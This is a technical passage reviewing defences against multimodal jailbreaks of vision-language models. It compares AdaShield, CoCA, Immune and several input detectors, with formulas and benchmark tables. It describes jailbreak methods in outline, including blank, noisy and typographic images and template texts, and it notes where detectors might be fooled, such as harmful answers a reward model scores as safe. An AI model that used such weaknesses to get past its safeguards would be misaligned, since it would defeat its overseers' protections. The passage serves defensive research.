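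AdaShield could still help because the second part of its instruction also covers the request. Results from Ghosal and colleagues, who developed Immune, suggest that AdaShield does help. On LLaVA-1.6, Immune lowered the ASR of text-based jailbreaks by 57.8 points compared with no defence and by 16.8 points compared with the best earlier defence, so that earlier defence must have lowered it by about 41 points. It was probably AdaShield, which did much better than CoCA in their overall averages.

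Blank and noisy images are two of the four image types in JailBreakV-28K. If AdaShield had no effect on those two, ASR would have had to fall by about 82 points on the other two to produce the average fall of 41 points. That is unlikely, because the average undefended ASR across the tested models was only 52.6%. AdaShield's instruction therefore probably helps even when the image is empty, although this calculation can't show whether it helps as much as it does with a photograph.

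In one example from Ghosal and colleagues, a noisy image accompanied a request about delivering malware by email. Only Immune produced a refusal, while AdaShield and the other defences failed. The example was chosen to illustrate Immune's advantage.

### CoCA's amplified safety principle

In *CoCA*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024) noticed that models became somewhat safer with harmful images when the prompt included a short safety principle, such as "The assistant cannot provide answers related to illegal activities." They concluded that the models could still recognise the harm but responded to it too weakly. The researchers therefore amplified the principle's effect.

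Before each new token, the model computes its scores twice with the same image and request, once with the principle and once without. If ℓ_S is a token's score with the principle and ℓ₀ its score without, the new score is

ℓ_new = ℓ_S + α(ℓ_S − ℓ₀)

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "Sure" and "Sorry". Without the principle, "Sure" scores 3 and "Sorry" scores 1, so the model picks "Sorry" 12% of the time. The principle changes the scores to 2.8 and 2, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 31%. With α = 4, the value used in the main experiments, the scores become 2 and 6, and the model picks "Sorry" 98% of the time.

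The principle should hardly change the scores on harmless requests, which should leave little to amplify. The next table gives the ASR in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over six scenarios in MM-SafetyBench.

| Image | No defence | Principle only | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 25.6 | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| Typographic | 57.2 | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| Combined | 62.5 | 60.5 | 47.7 |

CoCA cut the ASR by 55% for typographic images, but only by 27% for SD images and 24% for combined ones. The principle alone also had its largest effect on typographic images. CoCA is limited in this way because it can only amplify an effect that the principle already has. The principle doesn't mention the image, so it still applies when the image is blank, unlike the first part of AdaShield's instruction.

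Amplification can also magnify a principle's unwanted effects. Gao and colleagues tried a longer principle that lists examples such as drug trafficking and fraud. On typographic images about illegal activity, the principle alone lowered the ASR from 52.5% to 41.2%, but adding CoCA raised it to 54.6%. They suspect that models have difficulty following complex instructions.

### Immune's decoding rule

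Immune uses a safety reward model, which scores how safe an answer is, instead of a principle. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens and estimates how safe the finished answer would be after each one. If p(z) is the model's probability for token z and Q(z) the estimated safety reward, the new probability is

p_new(z) = p(z) · exp(Q(z)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller α gives safety more weight. Unlike in CoCA, where a larger α strengthens the defence, a larger α here weakens it.

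Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, with estimated rewards of −1 and 2. With α = 1, the products are 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.33 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives "Sorry" a probability of about 69%. With α = 2, its probability is only about 33%.

Immune repeats this calculation for every token, so it can still turn an answer towards safety after a compliant first word. However, it can only choose among the candidates, and the reward can't add a safe continuation if they don't include one. Ghosal and colleagues found that ten candidates and α = 1 gave the best balance of safety and utility on LLaVA-1.5.

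### What the bound assumes

Ghosal and colleagues also derive a limit on how far Immune can fall short of an ideal model. They define the gap as the ideal model's average safety reward on ordinary prompts minus Immune's average reward on jailbreaks. In simplified notation, the bound is

gap ≤ R_max · √((R̄ − R_min) / 2β) + α · KL(ideal ‖ base)

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards, and R̄ is the ideal model's average reward on ordinary prompts. The value β sets how closely jailbreaks must resemble ordinary prompts. The KL term measures how much the ideal model's answers differ from those of the undefended base model.

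In plain words, the bound assumes that:

- the reward model measures safety correctly
- the attacker lowers the reward but cannot stray far from ordinary prompts
- Immune finds the best possible compromise between the reward and the base model's own preferences

None of these is certain in practice. A reward model can make mistakes, and Immune estimates the rewards and considers only a few tokens. The assumption about the attacker also matters. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and R̄ is 0.8, the first term is about 0.63 when β = 1. When β = 0.4, it is 1, which is the largest gap possible, so the bound doesn't rule anything out.

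Ghosal and colleagues argue that the KL term is close to zero because current models have already had safety training. But the term concerns answers to jailbreaks, and a model that answers half of them harmfully is not close to ideal on those prompts. In the abstract on their project page, they promise "provable guarantees against jailbreaks", but in the published version they claim only a mathematical characterisation that offers insights.

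### Immune and preference training by image type

The supplement to *Immune* compares the defence with preference training on Qwen-VL. The comparison model comes from *VLFeedback*, which trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one. The preferences concerned helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, so safety was only part of the aim.

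The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for template texts from JailBreakV-28K, with the relative reduction in brackets. GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded. With Llama Guard as the judge, the image types rank in a different order by undefended ASR.

| Defence | Noise | SD | Photograph | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| DPO | 33.4 (28%) | 48.3 (8%) | 36.7 (31%) | 43.2 (19%) |
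| Immune with controlled decoding | 28.7 (38%) | 43.7 (16%) | 34.6 (35%) | 35.6 (33%) |
| Immune with Transfer Q\* | 24.6 (47%) | 29.2 (44%) | 22.7 (57%) | 30.4 (43%) |
| Immune, researchers' version | 10.3 (78%) | 21.3 (59%) | 18.2 (66%) | 20.2 (62%) |

Controlled decoding and Transfer Q\* are two existing ways to estimate Q. For a fair comparison, Ghosal and colleagues took the reward from the DPO model itself. This implicit reward for an answer y to an input x is

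r(x, y) = β log[π_DPO(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

where each π is the probability that a model gives to the answer, and β here is a setting from DPO training. The reward is high for answers that training made more likely. The supplement explicitly links the controlled-decoding row to this reward, and the Transfer Q\* row probably uses it too. The last row may use an external safety reward instead, in which case its larger reductions could come from a better reward rather than from better decoding.

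Even in the rows with the shared reward, decoding versus training isn't the only difference. If Immune's α equals β and its estimates are exact, combining the two formulas gives the DPO model's own probabilities. A smaller α shifts the probabilities further in the same direction, much as CoCA amplifies the effect of its principle. Some of Immune's advantage over DPO may therefore come from applying the same preferences more strongly. On 218 ordinary MM-Vet prompts, though, Immune's output diverged slightly less from the base model than the DPO model's did, with a KL divergence of 5.23 against 5.84.

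DPO and the researchers' version of Immune lowered ASR least on SD images. The difference is large for DPO, which lowered ASR by only 4 points on SD images but by almost 17 on photographs. If the test used all of the benchmark's roughly 4,584 template texts, even the 4-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With Immune, the remaining ASR on SD images is only about one point higher than on blank ones. Transfer Q\* lowered ASR slightly less on blank images than on SD images.

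Every defence in the table helped more on random noise than on SD images, even though noise looks less like ordinary training images. Unfamiliarity therefore seems unlikely to explain why the defences fail on SD images. The cause could instead be that SD images are the only ones in the benchmark that relate to the request. A related picture might reinforce the jailbreak text or help the model give a specific answer.

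The paper's averages are less useful than these figures because they overweight the rarer persuasion and logic texts. Some averages also differ from the plain means of their rows. In the supplement, Immune with controlled decoding beats DPO by a reported average of 2.75 points, but the plain means differ by only 1.8. For template texts alone, the difference is 4.7 points.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on static datasets and did not use attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows about the reward model could look for harmful answers that it scores as safe.

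A later method, SafeThink, applies similar steering to models that reason before they answer. According to *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, a thesis that covers both defences, SafeThink steers only the first one to three reasoning steps. The results in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) appear to cover the same twelve combinations of image type and text family. If so, the template ASR for one reasoning model was between 13% and 20% on every image type with SafeThink, and between 27% and 43% with LessThink, an alternative method. SafeThink's advantage would then extend to blank and noisy images.

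### Safety, utility and speed compared

The supplement to *Immune* compares AdaShield, CoCA and Immune on seven more scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, including economic harm, political lobbying and privacy. The table shows the mean ASR in per cent for each type of image.

| Model | Defence | SD | Typographic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 8.2 | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | AdaShield | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
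| LLaVA-1.5 | CoCA | 10.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Immune | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | None | 3.3 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | AdaShield | 1.2 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | CoCA | 16.0 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Immune | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

AdaShield and Immune worked about equally well on LLaVA-1.5, but on LLaVA-1.6 with typographic images, AdaShield did worse than no defence. This was due to privacy questions, on which the attack success rate rose from 19.2% with no defence to 39.2% with AdaShield.

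CoCA increased the ASR with SD images on both models, although Gao and colleagues had found a decrease. The wording of the principle may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues adapted their principles to the task, while the supplement describes CoCA with a principle about illegal activities. That principle may not cover political lobbying, which is usually legal. On LLaVA-1.6, CoCA raised the ASR for lobbying with SD images from zero to 31.4%.

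The next table gives the overall averages, with response times in seconds for three models.

| Measure | None | AdaShield | CoCA | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 52.56 | 24.63 | 35.03 | 11.51 |
| MM-Vet score | 34.07 | 27.25 | 31.25 | 33.75 |
| Time, LLaVA-1.5 | 3.52 | 3.62 | 7.02 | 4.98 |
| Time, Qwen-VL | 1.91 | 2.01 | 7.43 | 4.57 |
| Time, MiniGPT-4-13B | 24.56 | 24.92 | 37.86 | 27.90 |

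AdaShield added little delay but lowered the MM-Vet score by a fifth. Immune kept 99% of the score and took about 40% longer on LLaVA-1.5, but more than doubled the time on Qwen-VL. CoCA was the slowest because it runs the model twice for each token.

Immune's balance between safety and utility depends on α, which has to be chosen manually. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) criticise such manual tuning in reward-guided decoding generally and propose a method that uses explicit safety constraints.

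### When the defence changes the score

*Comparative Analysis of Inference-Time Defense Methods for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, 2026) compares AdaShield, RapGuard and SmoothVLM on eight newer InternVL and Qwen models. AdaShield and RapGuard both use safety prompts. RapGuard has the model explain why a request might be risky, then builds the prompt from that explanation. SmoothVLM alters the image at random several times and takes a majority vote among the answers.

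In the first version, from June, Nutfullin and colleagues identified refusals by keywords and concluded that combining all three made the models refuse 97% to 100% of harmless questions. In a revised version, they used a language model to check these labels and withdrew the conclusion. The keywords had marked 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless questions as refusals, while the check put the true number at about 138, or roughly 0.5% of the answers.

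The safety prompts caused most of the errors. A prompt that asks for a safety assessment can make the model write that a request is "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answer it normally. The keyword program matches those words and counts the answer as a refusal. On harmful requests, the same mistake would make a defence look safer than it is, because harmful answers that contain a safety phrase would be counted as refusals.

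The revised version also excludes the results for MM-SafetyBench and for the part of JailBreakV-28K with images, because the test inputs failed its checks, so it provides no evidence by image type. It keeps the typographic images from FigStep. With a simplified form of AdaShield's static prompt, the share of answers scored as safe rose from 88.2% to 99.6% on InternVL3.5-8B and from 92.0% to 100% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The other six models already scored above 95% without the prompt. These scores still rely on keywords, and the program also counted empty answers as safe.

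The simplified AdaShield prompt caused few refusals of harmless questions, at most an estimated 3.2% for any model. AdaShield's 20% loss on MM-Vet may still be consistent with this, because that result comes from older models and an instruction to look for danger could make answers less accurate without making the model refuse. Nutfullin and colleagues could not measure accuracy because their multiple-choice prompts left out the answer options.

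## Detectors that screen the input

Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so several input detectors learn what normal inputs look like and flag any that differ, an approach called out-of-distribution detection.

A detector that mainly measures how unusual an image is could block harmless images such as a child's crayon drawing, a grainy night-time photograph or a blank page uploaded by accident, because they may look unlike the training pictures. It could also let through a harmful request that comes with an ordinary photograph.

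### How AUROC works

Most detectors give each input a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank inputs, regardless of the threshold chosen. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three harmful inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each harmful input with each harmless one gives nine pairs, and the harmful input scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless inputs tend to score higher than harmful ones.

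### HiddenDetect

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, look for signs of refusal in the VLM's own activations. They build a refusal vector, r, with one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary. The entry is 1 for twenty tokens such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately", and 0 for the rest. At each layer, HiddenDetect takes the last token's hidden state and converts it into vocabulary scores, h, with the matrix that the model uses to choose its words. It then computes the cosine similarity

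F = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

HiddenDetect combines the values of F from the layers that best separated a few harmful examples from a few harmless ones. In the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6, these are layers 16 to 29. The gap between harmful and harmless requests tends to be largest in the middle layers and to shrink towards the output, so HiddenDetect can flag a request that the model would answer.

With jailbreak requests, this signal peaked later when an SD image was attached than when the request was only text. HiddenDetect may therefore share some of the weakness it is meant to compensate for. A blank image that weakens a model's tendency to refuse could also lower the score. On a model that becomes stricter with images, a blank image could cause false alarms. The original experiments did not include blank or noisy images.

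### JailDAM

HiddenDetect needs access to the model's internals. The detector that Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, propose does not, so it also works with hosted models. GPT-4o first turns written content policies into about 40 short concepts for each category of harm, such as "counterfeit goods" or "phishing attempts". CLIP converts the concepts into vectors, which form the memory. For a new text or image with CLIP vector e, JailDAM computes

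z = softmax(e · Pᵀ / √d)

where P contains the concept vectors and d is their length. The result, z, shows how the input's similarity is spread over the unsafe concepts.

An autoencoder, a small network that compresses data and rebuilds it, learns to reproduce z for harmless inputs only. It should do badly on patterns it has not seen, so the detector treats a large error as a sign of harm. This step cannot distinguish a harmful pattern from one that is only unfamiliar. A white square also has some pattern of similarity to the concepts, and if the training data had no blank images, the autoencoder might rebuild that pattern poorly whether or not the request is harmful.

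JailDAM also updates its memory during use. When an input closely matches a stored concept, JailDAM replaces the least-used concept with the part of the input that the stored concepts don't explain. An input's score can therefore depend on what other users sent earlier.

### SelfGuard

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trains only on harmless inputs, but it alters copies of them to imitate three features of jailbreaks. The training set has just 239 image-text pairs.

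- **Mismatch:** They pair a question with the wrong picture, change a key word in it, or black out half the image.
- **Toxicity:** They insert an unsafe concept into the question and write it on the image.
- **Format:** They add a role-play instruction to the question and a harmless phrase such as "cute puppy" to the image.

SelfGuard learns a separate score for each feature, again from CLIP vectors, and adds them with learned weights:

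E = α · mismatch + β · format + γ · toxicity

The detector classifies an input with a high E as harmful. Blank images could be a problem for this design because they match no question and resemble the half-blacked-out pictures that the detector is trained to treat as suspicious.

### Published scores

The table shows AUROC on three benchmarks, with harmless inputs from MM-Vet. GradSafe examines the model's gradients, and VLGuard-7B is the safety-trained LLaVA, used here to label inputs as safe or unsafe.

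| Detector | JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| GradSafe-7B | 0.908 | 0.851 | 0.680 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.863 | 0.830 | 0.862 |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.577 |
| VLGuard-7B | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

All the rows except SelfGuard's come from the test by Nian and colleagues, and Jing and colleagues repeat them unchanged. That test had 528 harmful inputs and 218 harmless ones. Its percentages are consistent with only about 150 inputs from JailBreakV-28K, which would give JailDAM's AUROC a standard error of about 0.013, so SelfGuard's lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that it is better than JailDAM. JailDAM's result is also uncertain because an ablation by Nian and colleagues gives 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K instead of 0.947.

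HiddenDetect's results vary even more between papers. Jiang, Gao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench with the 7B version of LLaVA-1.6, compared with the 0.827 above. Both tests used MM-Vet for their harmless inputs.

A detector with a high AUROC can also block many harmless inputs. Jing and colleagues tried several thresholds for SelfGuard, and their figures are consistent with 218 harmful and 218 harmless inputs. At a threshold of 0.35, SelfGuard caught all the harmful inputs but blocked about 17% of the harmless ones. At 0.45 it caught 92% of the harmful inputs and blocked about 5.5% of the harmless ones, and at 0.50 it caught only 69% of the harmful inputs. If one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, SelfGuard at the 0.45 threshold would block about 60 harmless requests for every jailbreak it caught.

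On a newer model, a detector may offer little beyond a safety prompt. Without a defence, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 53.2% of harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. It refused 99.5% with SelfGuard, which tells the model to refuse flagged inputs, and the same share with AdaShield's static prompt. With AdaShield's prompt, it refused only about one of the 218 harmless requests.

### Image type as a shortcut

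A detector might do well on these benchmarks by recognising the type of image instead of detecting harm. The harmless questions in MM-Vet come mostly with photographs, charts and other everyday pictures. Of the 28,000 harmful cases in JailBreakV-28K, 5,000 have an ordinary photograph, and the rest have blank, noisy, generated or typographic images.

Imagine a detector that ignores the request and gives every blank, noisy, generated or typographic image a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. If MM-Vet had no images of these types, a harmful input would score higher than a harmless one 82% of the time and tie with it 18% of the time. The AUROC would be

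0.82 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.91

This is higher than HiddenDetect-13B's result, although the detector uses no information about harm. A real detector would do somewhat worse, since MM-Vet includes pictures of writing. The small test sample also may not have the same mix of images as the full benchmark.

Another shortcut is to check whether the text relates to the image. MM-Vet's questions are about their pictures, while most jailbreak texts in JailBreakV-28K come with an unrelated photograph, noise or a blank image. When Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard's three scores separately, the mismatch score did best on JailBreakV-28K, with an AUROC of 0.916. The toxicity score did best on MM-SafetyBench, where the pictures relate to the requests, with an AUROC of 0.914. The mismatch score may therefore be useful on JailBreakV-28K largely because of how Luo and colleagues paired its texts and images.

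CLIP-based detectors probably have enough information to recognise generated images. Qu and colleagues compared the real and AI-generated pictures in UnsafeBench, a set of 10,000 images labelled for safety. The two groups' embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces, were separated in a two-dimensional plot. The generated images also tended to be noisier and more complex. JailDAM and SelfGuard may use this difference, but neither paper gives results by image type, so the published AUROCs don't show whether they do.

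### Why simple image statistics are not enough

Some differences between image types are easy to measure. A blank image, for example, has a pixel entropy of zero, so a few lines of code could block every blank image. This filter would also block harmless blank images, and it would not stop attacks that use more ordinary pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested this kind of screen on the tiles from their twelve-tile pictures. The attack tiles were generated scenes and written parts of the request. The same-sized harmless tiles were photographs, fliers, invitations and a meme from the web. JPEG size had an AUROC of 0.63, and a threshold that caught 80% of the attack tiles also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, because the written tiles have low entropy. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.68, and a threshold that caught 80% of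 the attack tiles flagged 76% of the harmless ones.

The screen classified single tiles from one kind of attack, so a different attack might be easier to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to block images just because they are unusually simple or complex.

### False alarms on unusual harmless inputs

Jing and colleagues also tested harmless inputs that resemble jailbreaks. For one set, they changed MM-Vet questions by adding template-style instructions, making them longer or requiring several steps of reasoning. Three other sets used mismatched pictures, risky-sounding words and role-play. The table shows false positive rates in per cent.

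| Detector | Templates, long or complex questions | Mismatched picture | Risky-sounding words | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 20.2 | 3.7 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 26.6 | 4.6 | 54.1 | 8.7 |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 29.8 | 5.0 | 44.5 | 11.5 |
| JailDAM | 34.9 | 30.3 | 81.7 | 33.9 |
| VLGuard-7B | 39.9 | not given | not given | not given |

Even the best detector blocked one in five of the harmless questions in the first set. These changes mainly affect the text, so the results are weak evidence about unusual pictures. The mismatch results are more relevant. SelfGuard rarely blocked a harmless question just because its picture didn't fit, so the relatedness shortcut is a less likely explanation for its scores. JailDAM blocked nearly a third of such questions.

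A further test comes closer to separating image type from harm. The researchers put harmless questions in images styled like the harmful FigStep requests, and varied the fonts, sizes and colours in both groups. The table shows AUROC with MM-Vet questions as the harmless inputs, and with these FigStep-style questions instead.

| Detector | Harmless inputs from MM-Vet | Harmless questions written in images |
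|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.810 | 0.170 |

Once both groups had the same type of image, JailDAM and HiddenDetect-13B were only slightly better than guessing, and HiddenDetect-7B usually gave the harmless questions higher scores. This would happen if the detectors had been reacting to written words in the image. However, the written questions come from XSTest, whose questions are designed to sound risky, and risky words alone cause many false alarms. The test changes both the type of image and the wording, so it can't show which made the detectors perform worse.

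SelfGuard's near-perfect result needs a similar check. Each harmless image came with the instruction "Answer the question in the image." FigStep's usual instruction asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list. If the harmful images kept that instruction, SelfGuard could have separated the groups by the typed text alone. Testing both groups with the same instruction would show whether it did.

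In tests with optimised perturbations, SelfGuard's AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.999 and JailDAM's was between 0.789 and 0.890. The researchers don't mention any harmless images with random noise in these tests, so a detector could again have done well by recognising grain.

Detectors do worse when the input has no obvious sign of danger. On SIUO, a benchmark where the image and the text each seem safe but are unsafe together, AUROC was 0.854 for SelfGuard, 0.585 for JailDAM and 0.402 for HiddenDetect-13B.

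### The missing test

A direct test would pair each blank, noisy, generated or restyled picture with both a harmless request and a harmful one, as VLGuard does with its harmless training images. The harmless and harmful requests should also be similar in length and style, so that a detector can't rely on the form of the text.

Researchers could then report the AUROC for each image type, along with the false positive rate at a single threshold. About 200 harmless inputs per type would be enough to clearly distinguish a false positive rate of 5% on photographs from 15% on blank images. The test would be particularly useful for SelfGuard, because its low false positive rate on mismatched pictures may not hold for blank ones.

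### Adapting a detector to a new setting

*Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what happens when harmful and harmless inputs share the same kind of picture. The researchers trained simple classifiers with JailBreakV-28K as the unsafe data and questions about everyday photographs as the safe data, then tested the classifiers on scenes from cars, boats and a four-legged robot. They wrote the unsafe test requests for the same kinds of scene as the safe ones. Half the test inputs were unsafe, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

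| Setting | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 56.2% | 52.2% |
| Boat | 73.0% | 53.0% |
| Four-legged robot | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Adding the image lowered accuracy in two of the three settings. This fits the concern about image type, because a classifier that had learned to associate noise and blank images with danger would have learned nothing useful for judging an image of a street or a harbour. But the requests, such as an instruction to drive towards a pedestrian, also differed greatly from those in training, such as a request for malware.

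The researchers' method, J-DAPT, adapts the training data to the new setting and needs only harmless examples from it. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble the robot data, then applies a technique called CORAL. If x is a training vector, and C_G and C_R describe how the features vary together in the general and robot data, the adapted vector is

x′ = C_R^(1/2) · C_G^(−1/2) · x

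For a single feature, CORAL only changes the scale. If the feature's standard deviation is 4 in the general data and 2 in the robot data, CORAL halves every value. J-DAPT also combines text and image features with an attention layer, so the text can influence which parts of the image count.

With both steps, J-DAPT detected 98.85% of attacks on average. However, accuracy depended on the encoder, and with BLIP it was 0% on the car scenes. The researchers point out that reversing the labels would raise this to 100%. But the method is meant for operators who have no examples of robot jailbreaks, and they would have no way of knowing that the labels needed reversing.

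The same approach might help with unusual images, since an operator can easily collect harmless requests with blank, noisy or stylised pictures. Nobody seems to have tried this. Blank images might be a problem for CORAL because identical pictures have no variation for it to match.

### Masking suspicious patches

A false alarm does less damage if the detector hides part of the image instead of blocking the whole request. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, divide the image into patches and compare each one with descriptions of unsafe content. For a patch vector x and a description vector z, the cost of a match is

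C = 1 − cos(x, z)

GuardAlign uses optimal transport to match all the patches with the descriptions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It blacks out the patches that match most closely, then adds a safety instruction and increases the model's attention to it.

GuardAlign (ICLR 2026) claims to prove that optimal transport makes no more errors than cosine similarity. The proof fails because its last step treats an upper bound on the error of cosine similarity as a lower bound. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

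| Test | No defence | ECSO | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 46.0 | 23.4 | 10.3 |
| SD and typographic combined | 40.5 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| FigStep | 58.6 | 37.4 | 3.4 |
| Optimised noise with an added text suffix | 97.5 | 95.0 | 15.0 |

The method hardly affected ordinary use. LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, rose from 78.5% to 79.2%.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from detecting unsafe patches. Strengthening the safety instruction without masking lowered the unsafe rate on SPA-VL from 46.0% to 32.1%, and adding masking lowered it further to 10.3%. On hosted models, where only masking is possible, the gains were small. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score on SPA-VL, apparently out of 10, rose from 7.36 to 7.41.

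Zhu, Zhu and colleagues did not test blank images, random noise or art styles. On a blank image, every patch should get about the same score, so GuardAlign would mask all of them or none. Any protection would then have to come from the safety instruction, as with AMIA.
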